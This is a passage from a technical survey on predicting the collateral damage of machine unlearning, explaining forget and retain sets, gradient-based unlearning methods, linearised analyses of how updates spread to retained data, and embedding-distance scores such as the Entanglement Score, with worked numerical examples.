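# Measuring entanglement between forget and retain data to predict unlearning damage

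## What unlearning removes, and what a prediction of its damage must do

Machine unlearning removes chosen training data, or a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model. Developers may want this because a person asks a company to delete their records, a publisher objects to the use of its books, or a language model has learned things that would help someone build a weapon. They could train a new model without the unwanted material, but for a large model this is too expensive to do at every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model with a short run of further training, which often harms knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

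*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and used an early version of RMU (described below) to make Yi-34B, an open language model with 34 billion parameters, forget the biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell from 56.6% to 27.7% on introductory virology and from 88.2% to 81.9% on college biology. Both subjects are part of MMLU, a broad exam on which the model's average fell only 3.9 points, so the average barely showed the loss in virology. Zephyr-7B, a smaller model, lost 29.5 points in virology and less than one point in college biology. In both models, the harm to biology was mostly in virology, the subject closest to the material being forgotten.

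A developer who could predict this harm could protect the subjects at risk with extra training data, narrow the request, or choose another method. Researchers have proposed various scores for predicting it. Most assume that unlearning damages knowledge the model stores or processes together with the knowledge being removed.

### The basic terms

The *forget set* is the examples or knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* is the examples or knowledge that should stay unchanged. *Collateral damage* is the loss of performance that unlearning causes outside the forget set. The split between the two sets is exact for an image classifier with a known list of training images. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) defines the retain set as every training example outside the forget set. The split is much looser for a language model. In the virology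 example, the forget set consisted of research papers and code-repository passages that represented whole fields, and the training run protected only Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The model should have kept its knowledge of textbook virology, but the run used no virology text to preserve it. The WMDP team had collected ordinary biology papers for this purpose but left them out because the method worked better when the protected text was unlike the forget text.

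A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called the input's *hidden state* or embedding. Inputs that the network treats similarly tend to have hidden states that are close together. The network's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the right answer. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or part of a word). The *gradient* of the loss is a vector that lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training lowers the loss by taking small steps against the gradient.

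*Entanglement* is the degree to which forget and retain data share representations, parameters or processing in a model. This deliberately broad definition follows *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). Any one score captures only part of entanglement. For example, the Entanglement Score of Zhao and colleagues compares the spread of hidden states within the two sets with the separation between them, but does not directly measure shared parameters.

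### How the methods work

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training: it takes steps along the gradient of the forget loss, so that the model becomes worse at the forget set. Nothing in this procedure protects other knowledge, and it has a record of large losses in general performance. Many methods therefore add a *retain term* and minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

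where θ stands for the parameters and λ sets how hard the method pushes towards forgetting. NegGrad+, Gradient Difference and weighted gradient ascent all belong here.

*Random labels*, a method for classifiers, trains the model on the forget examples with wrong or random classes as their labels. A variant called SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that matter most to the forget set.

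Language models allow a softer form of replacement, *overwriting with generic answers*. "Who's Harry Potter" trains the model on text from the novels, with continuations specific to the books replaced by generic ones, so that it answers a question about Harry's school as someone who doesn't know the books might. Similarly, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the topic.

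*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts it among the most widely used methods. With h(x) for the hidden state of input x at a chosen layer, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

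where u is a random direction, c a fixed length, θ₀ the original parameters and α the weight on protection. The left-hand term drags every forget input towards one meaningless point. The right-hand term holds retain inputs where they were. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

### Two ways to count damage

One way to measure damage is to compare the unlearned model with the original. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) does this with the knowledge-delta, which is the original model's accuracy on a topic minus the unlearned model's. Another way is to compare the unlearned model with a *retraining reference*, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) explains that comparison with the original measures how much changed, while comparison with retrained models tests whether the change was the right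 one.

The two can disagree, because the forget set may have taught the model things about the retain set too. Suppose that a forget set of virology papers also contained a good deal of immunology, and that four models take the same immunology exam:

| Model | Accuracy | Change from original | Difference from retraining reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – | +6 |
| Retraining reference | 74% | −6 | – |
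| Unlearned model A | 74% | −6 | 0 |
| Unlearned model B | 79% | −1 | +5 |

A is more damaged than B if we measure damage against the original model. But A matches the reference exactly, while B still benefits from papers it should have unlearned.

The measured damage from unlearning can depend on which model is used as the baseline. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, to compare image classifiers before and after whole classes are removed. In one setting, the probe's accuracy on the retained classes was 94.03% for the original model and 85.64% for a model retrained without the removed classes. An unlearned model that scored 85.64% would have lost more than eight points compared with the original model, but nothing compared with the retrained one.

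*Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", argues for using the reference model as the baseline. Unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference has, and a capability that remains after unlearning but is absent from the reference is a sign of remaining influence. Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model for this purpose, so *Position* accepts the best available substitute as long as researchers name it. Most work on language models uses the original model as the baseline, while most work on small image classifiers uses the reference, so results from the two fields are less comparable than their shared vocabulary suggests.

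There is a further complication on the classifier side. Zhao and colleagues fold three comparisons with the reference into one "tug-of-war" score:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - d_{\text{forget}})(1 - d_{\text{retain}})(1 - d_{\text{test}}),$$

where each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that set. A perfect match gives 1. A 20-point miss on the forget set alone gives 0.8, and so does a 20-point miss on the retain set alone. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise averages its differences from the retrained model over retained accuracy, test accuracy, forget accuracy and a privacy attack. Such totals are reasonable for grading a method. But a score that predicts a low total may be predicting failure to forget, and collateral damage is a different thing.

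The choice of baseline also affects what a good prediction means. Forget data that closely resembles the retain data probably helped the model learn the retain data, so even retraining without it would lower retain accuracy somewhat. A score may correlate with change from the original model partly because it predicts this loss, which no better unlearning method could prevent.

### Three questions that get confused

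"Entanglement predicts damage" can be an answer to at least three questions, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

With the model, method and forget set fixed, a score must rank the retained examples by how much unlearning will hurt them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how far each retained example lies from the forget set in the space of hidden states, and how much the model's answer to that example changes after unlearning. Answers to nearer examples changed more. A developer can use such a result to decide which examples deserve extra protection during training.

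One kind of prediction compares forget sets by how much damage unlearning them will do, with the model and method held fixed. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement and ran the same methods on each. This kind of prediction is useful to someone who can still decide what to remove. A score that identifies the worst-hit retained examples within every run may still fail to predict which run will do the most damage overall.

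*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) addresses both questions at once by predicting damage for pairs of a forget set and an evaluation set. Only some of the evaluation sets share the forget set's topic, and damage was larger on those. A predictor could therefore do quite well over all pairs just by identifying the same-topic ones, even if it couldn't rank forget sets by the damage they cause.

A prediction can compare the harm from unlearning across models or across methods. Comparing models means keeping the data and the method fixed. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, with biology separated from other knowledge to different degrees, and unlearned biology from each. Comparing methods is harder, because a score computed from only the original model and two data sets is the same for every method. It cannot rank RMU against gradient ascent without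 added information about how each method works. Rinberg and colleagues applied eight methods to the same model and traced how the damage spread from the target.

The direction of a prediction may depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores how strongly each fact about the Harry Potter novels connects to other such facts. After unlearning with the "Who's Harry Potter" method, well-connected facts were still somewhat easier to recall, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drift from the original model, the correlation was negative, and the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. All these facts belonged to the forget set, so the result concerns leftover memory, not collateral damage. It still gives reason not to assume that a high score means more harm under every method. The return of forgotten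 knowledge after further training is a separate outcome that needs its own evidence.

### What a fair test needs

The score must come from the model before unlearning, because hidden states from the unlearned model already contain the effects of the procedure. RMU, for example, moves the hidden states of forget inputs to a distant point by design, so a distance measured afterwards would partly reflect that shift.

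Damage also needs to be compared at *equal forgetting*, because any method looks harmless if it stops early enough. In Su and colleagues' experiments on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, plain gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the forget set (the exponential of the average loss) by 12.85, while two gentler methods, negative preference optimization and UNDIAL, multiplied it by no more than 1.65. If gradient ascent also does more damage elsewhere, some of the excess may come from forgetting more.

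Wybitul and colleagues handle this by running each method at four to six settings, with five random seeds, and drawing the retain-forget trade-off: the rise in retained loss at every level of forget loss. They then compare the models where the forget loss has risen by 0.4 from each model's own starting value. Su and colleagues divide instead:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before}) \text{ on the evaluation set}}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before}) \text{ on the forget set}} .$$

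If unlearning quadruples the perplexity of the forget set and doubles that of the evaluation set, ρ is 0.5. Dividing damage by forgetting takes less compute because it needs only one run per forget set, but it fully corrects for differences in forgetting only if damage grows in proportion to forgetting. If damage speeds up late in a run, a longer run will have a higher ρ on the same data.

Finally, the test needs held-out cases. Su and colleagues drew 100 forget sets from ten topics and computed 80 features for each pair, so a predictor could easily fit accidents of particular topics. They used nine topics for development, leaving out one at a time, and kept the tenth for a final check. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, a boosted ensemble of decision trees explained 87% of the variance in damage across the nine topics but only 26% on the tenth. A plain linear model went from 79% to 75%.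 A single held-out topic is weak evidence about which predictor is better, but the ensemble's drop shows how much a score on the development topics can overstate accuracy on a new one.

Many of these studies report a *rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, which measures how well the ranking of cases by predicted damage matches their ranking by actual damage. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. With four forget sets, swapping the middle two gives 0.8. Because only the order counts, the rank correlation can be 1 even when every prediction is ten times too small. A high rank correlation is therefore enough for choosing which forget sets to examine first, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy will fall by less than, say, two points.

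## How an update on forget data reaches retained data

A neural network uses the same parameters to process every input, so an update computed from forget data alone can change its answer to a retained question. A short calculation gives the size of that change for one small step, and many entanglement scores approximate part of that calculation.

### One step of gradient ascent

Let ℓ_f be the loss on a forget example and ℓ_r the loss on a retained one. One step of gradient ascent with step size η moves the parameters from θ to θ + η∇ℓ_f(θ). If the step is small, the retained loss changes by about

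$$\ell_r(\theta + \eta\nabla\ell_f) - \ell_r(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell_r, \nabla\ell_f\rangle .$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the results. It is positive when the same parameter change raises both losses, so forgetting one example damages the other. When it is negative, ascent on the forget example improves the retained one. Improvements and damage can cancel across a retain set, so some examples may be damaged even when the average is near zero. The formula also omits terms of order η², which have a substantial effect.

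The calculation works for any method if the method's own update replaces η∇ℓ_f. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so the plain inner product gives the wrong weights. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the optimiser's scaling into the inner product. They proved that, to first order, a small update leaves every retained loss unchanged exactly when it is perpendicular to all the retained gradients. They measured entanglement as the length of the part of the forget gradient that lies in the space spanned by the retained gradients.

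Their unlearning method removes that part before each step. Adding it to SimNPO, a relative of negative preference optimization, improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31% on a measure of how readily the model completes a memorised text. So at least some collateral damage comes from the overlap between gradients. The protection is incomplete because the method builds the space from a small batch of retained examples and does not correct for the second-order terms.

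### Similar hidden states and similar errors

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear, and so is the layer with which a language model scores possible next tokens. It multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W to give one number, a *logit*, for each class or token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is the *output error* δ = p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to W is the matrix δhᵀ, and the inner product of two such matrices splits into two factors:

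$$\langle \delta_r h_r^{\top},\, \delta_f h_f^{\top}\rangle = (h_r\cdot h_f)\,(\delta_r\cdot\delta_f).$$

The left factor is the similarity of the hidden states, and the right factor is the similarity of the output errors. Suppose that the forget example is a picture of a cat, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for car. Its output error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Take three retained pictures whose hidden states have the same positive inner product with that of the forget picture:

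| Retained picture | Probabilities (cat, dog, car) | Output error | Product with forget error | Retained loss after one ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.19 | Rises |
| Dog | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, −0.40, 0.10 | −0.16 | Falls |
| Obvious cat | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | Hardly changes |

A score based on hidden states alone is the same for all three. Embedding scores and gradient scores therefore agree when the retained examples have similar output errors, as examples of one class with similar confidence do, and disagree when the errors differ in sign or size. Using the cosine instead of the inner product also changes the score, because the cosine divides out the lengths of the vectors. The two cats' output errors have cosines of 0.996 and 0.98 with the forget error, so a cosine score is nearly the same for both, even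 though the model is much surer of one than of the other.

Earlier layers add terms of their own. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their decomposition for one step of ordinary training:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_r) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_r)\,\mathcal{K}(x_r,x_f)\,\mathcal{G}(x_f) + O(\eta^2).$$

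Here 𝒢 is the output error on the training example, and 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The matrix 𝒦, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, compares how the logits of the two examples respond to every parameter in the model. Gradient ascent reverses the formula's sign. 𝒦 reduces to the inner product h_r·h_f if only the last layer is trainable, but if all layers are trainable, that inner product is one of many terms, and basing a score on one layer's hidden states means guessing the others. Answers with many tokens complicate the calculation further, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token.

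### Many steps, and harm that the gradient misses

Unlearning takes more than one step. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out a whole run for linear regression, where the prediction for an input x is θ·x and the loss is the squared error. They delete one point x_f and take T steps of gradient ascent on it. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted point by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², so that error grows like compound interest. Each step also changes the error on a retained point x_r in proportion to x_r·x_f. Adding up the steps gives

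$$\text{error on } x_r = e_r + \frac{x_r\cdot x_f}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\Big[(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1\Big]\,e_f ,$$

where e_r and e_f are the original model's errors on the two points. Their Proposition 3.1 squares this, averages over the noise in the data and subtracts the loss of a model retrained without x_f:

$$\text{excess loss on } x_r = (x_r\cdot x_f)^2\; c\;\sigma^2 + \text{terms that shrink as } 1/n .$$

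The noise has variance σ², and n is the number of training points. The factor c depends on the step size, the number of steps and the deleted point, but not on the retained point.

If x_f = (1, 0), two retained points of equal length, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.995), have inner products with x_f of 0.8 and 0.1. The squares are 0.64 and 0.01, so the first point's excess loss is 64 times the second's. With η = 0.05, c is about 2.54 after ten steps, and the excess losses are about 1.63σ² and 0.03σ². After twenty steps, c is about 32.8 and both losses are about 13 times larger, but their ratio is still 64. In this model, similarity to x_f determines the ranking of the retained points by damage, and the amount of damage depends mostly on the number of steps.

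The ratio of damage to forgetting can change considerably as a run gets longer. In the same example, after ten steps, the loss on the deleted point has risen by about 5.7σ², and the ratio for the nearer retained point is 0.28. After twenty steps, that ratio is 0.47.

If the model fits the nearer retained point perfectly, so that e_r = 0, the point's loss is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, and the first-order formula gives no damage. Yet with e_f = 1, one ascent step moves its error from 0 to 0.08, and ten steps move it to about 1.28, for a squared loss of 1.63. A retained point with some error can improve at first. If e_r = 0.5 and e_f = −1, its loss falls from 0.25 to 0.18 after one step but is 0.60 after ten.

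Squaring a retained point's error after the update produces a term in e_r·e_f and a term in e_f², where e_r and e_f are the errors on the retained and forget points before the update. The inner product of the gradients measures the first term, which is positive for some retained points, negative for others, and averages close to zero. The first-order formula omits the second term, which is never negative. A gradient score can therefore miss harm to well-fitted examples, where e_r is close to zero, and in a large network these may be most of the training set.

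Classifiers have a similar problem. One ascent step on the last layer shifts the logits of a retained example by η(h_r·h_f)δ_f, which doesn't depend on the retained example's own error. In the table of cats and dogs, all three retained pictures get the same shift. The obvious cat is safer only because its correct logit is much higher than the others, and enough steps will close that gap.

### Random labels, and what training on retained data can repair

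Dolgova and Stich also analysed random labels, drawn by coin flip at each step, for logistic regression. Their model has at least as many parameters as training points, so it can fit every point exactly. They found that a retained point's logit changes by a weighted sum of the changes in the forget points' logits, plus a shrinkage term from weight decay. The weights come from projecting the retained point onto the space spanned by the forget points.

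With a single forget point and no weight decay, the change in a retained point's logit is (x_r·x_f)/‖x_f‖² times the change in the forget point's logit. Suppose training on random labels lowers the logit of the forget point (1, 0) from 3 (a probability of 95%) to 0 (50%), and two retained points also start with a logit of 3. The logit of (0.8, 0.6) falls by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which lowers its probability from 95% to 65%. The logit of (0.1, 0.995) falls by only 0.3, which lowers its probability to 94%. The effect on the logit is proportional here to the inner product, not to its square.

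Labels assigned by coin flip are also the wrong target. A model retrained without a picture of a cat will usually still classify it as a cat, because it has seen other cats. Training on random labels instead pushes the model's prediction for that picture toward 50/50, and its predictions for similar examples shift the same way. With weight decay, training to convergence brings the expected logit of every input to zero.

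The obvious remedy is to train on the retained data at the same time. Dolgova and Stich proved that, as weight decay goes to zero, training on the full retain set brings every retained point back to its retrained prediction. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs. For example, suppose a model has one retained point, x_r = (0.8, 0.6), whose logit should be 3, and one forget point, x_f = (1, 0). The retrained model is the smallest θ that fits the retained point, which is (2.4, 1.8). Unlearning with repair requires a logit of 3 on x_r and 0 on x_f, which gives θ = (0, 5). The two models agree exactly on the retained point, but on a new input halfway between the points, (0.9, 0.3), the retrained model gives a logit of 2.7 and the repaired model gives 1.5.

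Training on the retained point has fixed the model's output there, but the forget target still controls the rest of the direction towards x_f. Any test of an entanglement score therefore needs held-out examples close to the forget set. Researchers who measure damage only on examples that the unlearning run also trained on may find very little, and conclude that the score failed or that the method is harmless.

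### Deleting half of a class

Dolgova and Stich tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 56-layer convolutional network. They deleted half of the training pictures of couches and compared several methods with retraining, averaging over five runs. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Method | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Couches in the test set | Deleted couches |
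|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent trailed retraining by 1.3 points on all retained data and by 33.1 on the retained couches. It also forgot poorly, since its accuracy on the deleted couches was 21 points above the retrained model's and about the same as its accuracy on the retained couches. In effect, it made the model worse at couches in general. With 90% of the couches deleted, it trailed retraining by 5.1 points on all retained data and by 66.4 on the retained couches.

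Gradient ascent damaged the remaining couches at a higher rate than the other retained pictures, but most of the extra errors were in other classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so 250 couches remained among 49,750 retained pictures. Gradient ascent got roughly 650 more retained pictures wrong than retraining did, and only about 80 of those were couches. When Dolgova and Stich grouped all the pictures by how similar their hidden states were to the average deleted couch, the more similar groups had lost more accuracy, in both the training data and the test set. They found the same pattern for five other classes, and for a small vision transformer on photographs of house numbers. They didn't report how well similarity ranks individual pictures, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular score.

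The random-label method lost 5.3 points on all retained pictures, while fine-tuning on retained data, with no forgetting signal, lost 5.8. Most of the broad loss therefore probably came from the extra training itself, which no comparison of forget and retain data could predict. The forget data do seem to matter on the retained couches, where random labels did about seven points worse than fine-tuning.

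The last row tests whether wrong targets cause the harm. A small network, trained only on the 1,000 retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, predicts what a retrained model would output for each deleted couch. The main network then trains on those predictions instead of random labels. This method forgot more than gradient ascent did and kept 97.4% accuracy on the retained couches. The original model and the two data sets were the same in both cases, so how much of the possible damage occurs depends on what the method teaches the model about the forget data.

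### Leverage: how the retained data push back

A retain term changes the geometry as well as repairing individual points. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived the exact difference in outputs between an unlearned and a retrained model for linear regression. They consider gradient ascent with a retain term, where ρ is the weight on forgetting, and assume that it runs until it settles. Let H_r be the curvature of the retained loss, which is large in directions where the retained data strongly resist a change. The *cross-leverage* of a forget point on a retained point is

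$$k_{rf} = x_r^{\top} H_r^{-1} x_f .$$

Cross-leverage is an inner product that gives less weight to directions the retained data already constrain. For x_f = (1, 0) and x_r = (0.8, 0.6), a curvature of 1 in both directions gives a cross-leverage of 0.8. If the retain set has many examples that vary along the horizontal axis, so that the curvature there is 10, cross-leverage drops to 0.08. The forget update then has a tenth of the influence, even though the two points are as similar as before.

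The *self-leverage* of a forget point, k_ff = x_fᵀH_r⁻¹x_f, measures how distinctive the point is given the retained data. With a single forget point, the difference from retraining in the output on x_r is

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{rf}}{1-\frac{\rho}{n}k_{ff}}\cdot e_f^{-},$$

where e_f⁻ is the retrained model's error on the forget point. Self-leverage acts as an amplifier. If (ρ/n)k_ff is 0.3, it multiplies the difference by 1.4. At 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and at 1 the objective no longer has a minimum to settle at. A distinctive forget point can therefore do more harm than its cross-leverage suggests if the method pushes hard. The retrained model's error is (1 + k_ff/n) times the original model's, so a developer can compute the whole expression before unlearning.

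For gradient ascent without a retain term, H_r drops out, leaving plain inner products. To predict damage, the right measure of overlap between two data sets therefore depends on the unlearning method.

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail tested the formula's nonlinear version on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing its predictions with the output changes that gradient ascent with a retain term produced. For random forget sets, the predicted and actual changes on retained digits had a correlation of 0.72, against 0.40 for a version that used plain inner products. When the forget set was all examples of one digit, the correlation was 0.95 for the nonlinear version and 0.59 for the inner-product version.

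Deleting a whole digit did more harm than deleting a random set, but overlap was not the main reason. The whole-digit sets had 1.3 times the cross-leverage and 1.6 times the self-leverage of the random sets, but 4.6 times the forget error. Part of this came from their size, since they were about twice as large. Still, the average change in retained outputs more than tripled, even though the rule for setting ρ resulted in a weaker push on the whole-digit sets. A score based only on geometry would not have captured much of the difference between these forget sets.

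### When forget data resemble everything else

The argument so far has concerned pairs of examples. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent, meaning that one set carries information about the other.

The simplest case is a forget set chosen at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about equally well on them and on test examples, since both are new to it and nothing else distinguishes them. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive a bound on the difference: for a random set of 1,000 examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by five points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent that drives forget accuracy well below test accuracy has therefore lowered it too far. The ascent also tends to lower test accuracy, because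 the two kinds of example are alike.

Their analysis of logistic regression shows that the update can point the wrong way from the start. If a model is trained on 100 identical examples and ten must be forgotten, retraining on the other 90 gives the same model as before, because the average loss hasn't changed. But if an unlearning method minimises the average retained loss minus the average forget loss, the two cancel exactly. Only weight decay is left, and it pulls the model's weight to zero. The method therefore erases everything the model learned, when the original model needed no change. In less extreme cases, the retrained and unlearned models lie on opposite sides of the original, so stopping early doesn't help.

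Later training on retained data doesn't always undo the harm, either. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trained a two-parameter network on 14 points in four clusters, then used the method to forget two of the four points in one cluster. The gradients of the forgotten pair cancelled those of the remaining pair. The decision boundary then moved to a position that classified ten of the 12 retained points correctly, while retraining would have got 11 right. That position is a local minimum of the loss on retained data, and fine-tuning couldn't move the boundary out of it. Dolgova and Stich's proof that later training repairs the damage relies on logistic regression having no such local minima.

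In experiments on image classifiers, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. The hardest forget sets were made of the examples that most influenced the model's predictions. They attribute the failures to dependence between the forget and retain sets, though they proved this only for simple models and leave open which correlations do the most harm. They suggest a matrix of influences between forget and retain examples as a possible score. This matrix is close to cross-leverage, but they didn't test whether it predicts failure.

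### Where the linear account stops

All of these formulas treat the network as linear in its parameters near some starting point, which can be a good approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original parameters behaves like training a linear model with a fixed kernel. Without such a penalty, the kernel can drift. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel stays nearly constant only in very wide networks with small learning rates. The same paper reports a weaker finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. The formulas may therefore still rank retained examples correctly by how much an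 update affects them, even when every predicted effect size is wrong.

The effect of gradient ascent on retained data is harder to predict than that of ordinary fine-tuning, because ascent increases the error and so makes each step larger, whereas descent slows as the error shrinks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a training method that lowers the probability of rejected answers. It attributes an unintended fall in the probability of preferred answers to these negative updates, which make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. A similarity score computed at the start does not measure that curvature.

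Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail give the best indication of when the linear account holds. Their predictions on small networks succeeded for models almost indistinguishable from the retrained model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ) of at most 0.00001. They also started those runs from the retrained model. When they started one from the original model, as any real unlearning run must, it settled on a different model and the prediction failed. For gradient ascent without a retain term, the divergence was between 0.7 and 3, and the predictions were useless.

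They also tested leverage on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using questions about fictitious authors. They computed approximate scores once, from the original model, and then ran three unlearning methods. Across five combinations of method and forget set, the rank correlation between cross-leverage and each retained example's eventual difference from a retrained model was between 0.26 and 0.49. This is well above chance, even though the final models were thousands of times further from retraining than in the successful tests on small networks. But the retained example's own loss or gradient length, computed before unlearning, predicted the difference about as well and sometimes better. Neither depends on the forget set, so the correlations may largely reflect how fragile each retained example is under any update, rather than how closely it is tied to the knowledge being removed.

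## Distances between whole sets of embeddings

Several scores help people choose between possible forget sets by giving each set a single number. They treat the hidden states of the forget and retain sets as two clouds of points and measure the distance between the clouds. Much of this work builds on Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the Entanglement Score (ES) and tested it on image classifiers.

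### The Entanglement Score

Zhao and colleagues take the hidden state h of every training image from the original model's penultimate layer, just before the layer that scores the classes. ES divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between their means:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert h_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert h_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)} .$$

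R is the retain set, F is the forget set, μ_R and μ_F are their mean hidden states, and μ is the mean over all the training data.

Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions or more, but a one-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. If the retained points are {0, 2} and the forget points are {4, 6}, the two means are 1 and 5, and the overall mean is 3. Every point lies 1 away from the mean of its own set, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. Both means lie 2 away from the overall mean, so the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4, and ES is 0.5. If the forget points move to {1, 3}, the numerator is still 2, but the means are now 1 and 2, so the denominator falls to 0.25 and ES rises to 8.

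For two sets of equal size, the formula reduces to 4V/D², where V is the numerator and D is the distance between the two means. When the forget set is much smaller than the retain set, the formula approaches 2V/D². Halving D therefore quadruples the score, which has no upper limit.

### What the averages hide

If the forget points are instead {−3, 5}, their mean is 1, the same as the mean of the retained points, so the denominator is zero and ES is infinite. Yet each forget point is 3 units from the nearest retained point, whereas in the example with an ES of 8, every forget point had a retained neighbour 1 unit away.

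Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Instance-Level Difficulty*, argue that ES can misrepresent how the two sets are mixed because it averages hidden states, especially in a model that has not learned the data well. They did not test this directly, but the problem is likely to be common in classifiers, because a classifier's hidden states form a separate cluster for each class. Suppose that one class has retained points {−11, −9} and forget points {−8, −6}, and another has retained points {9, 11} and forget points {6, 8}. In both classes the forget points are shifted 3 units towards zero. When the classes are pooled, the shifts cancel and the two sets have the same mean, so ES is infinite, although it is only 0.89 within each class.

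Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, measured ES both ways on image classifiers. For three forget sets, the pooled scores were 30.5, 95.3 and 32.4, while the class-by-class scores averaged 2.5, 6.7 and 2.5. Pooling made the scores more than ten times as high but left the sets in almost the same order.

A single score for the whole retain set can also hide the retained data most at risk. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) used the "aquarium fish" class of CIFAR-100 as the forget set in one experiment. Several methods, including SalUn, reduced accuracy on the retained classes, particularly on the four other kinds of fish. Those four make up about 4% of the 99 retained classes, so they have little effect on the retain set's average hidden state or average accuracy.

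Using a local measure instead of averages is not enough to predict every kind of difficulty. Rizwan and colleagues unlearned single images from classifiers and compared the difficulty with the density of the remaining training data around each image, measured as average kernel similarity. They found no clear relation for any of four methods. But their difficulty score combined how well the image was forgotten with performance on the whole test set. For the three methods other than SalUn, the score ranked the images in almost the same order as test accuracy did (rank correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). Unlearning an image with many close neighbours could harm performance on those neighbours considerably without much changing accuracy on the whole test set.

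### Maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance

Two other measures can tell clouds apart even when their means coincide. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 beyond a distance set by the bandwidth σ. The squared MMD is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between them:

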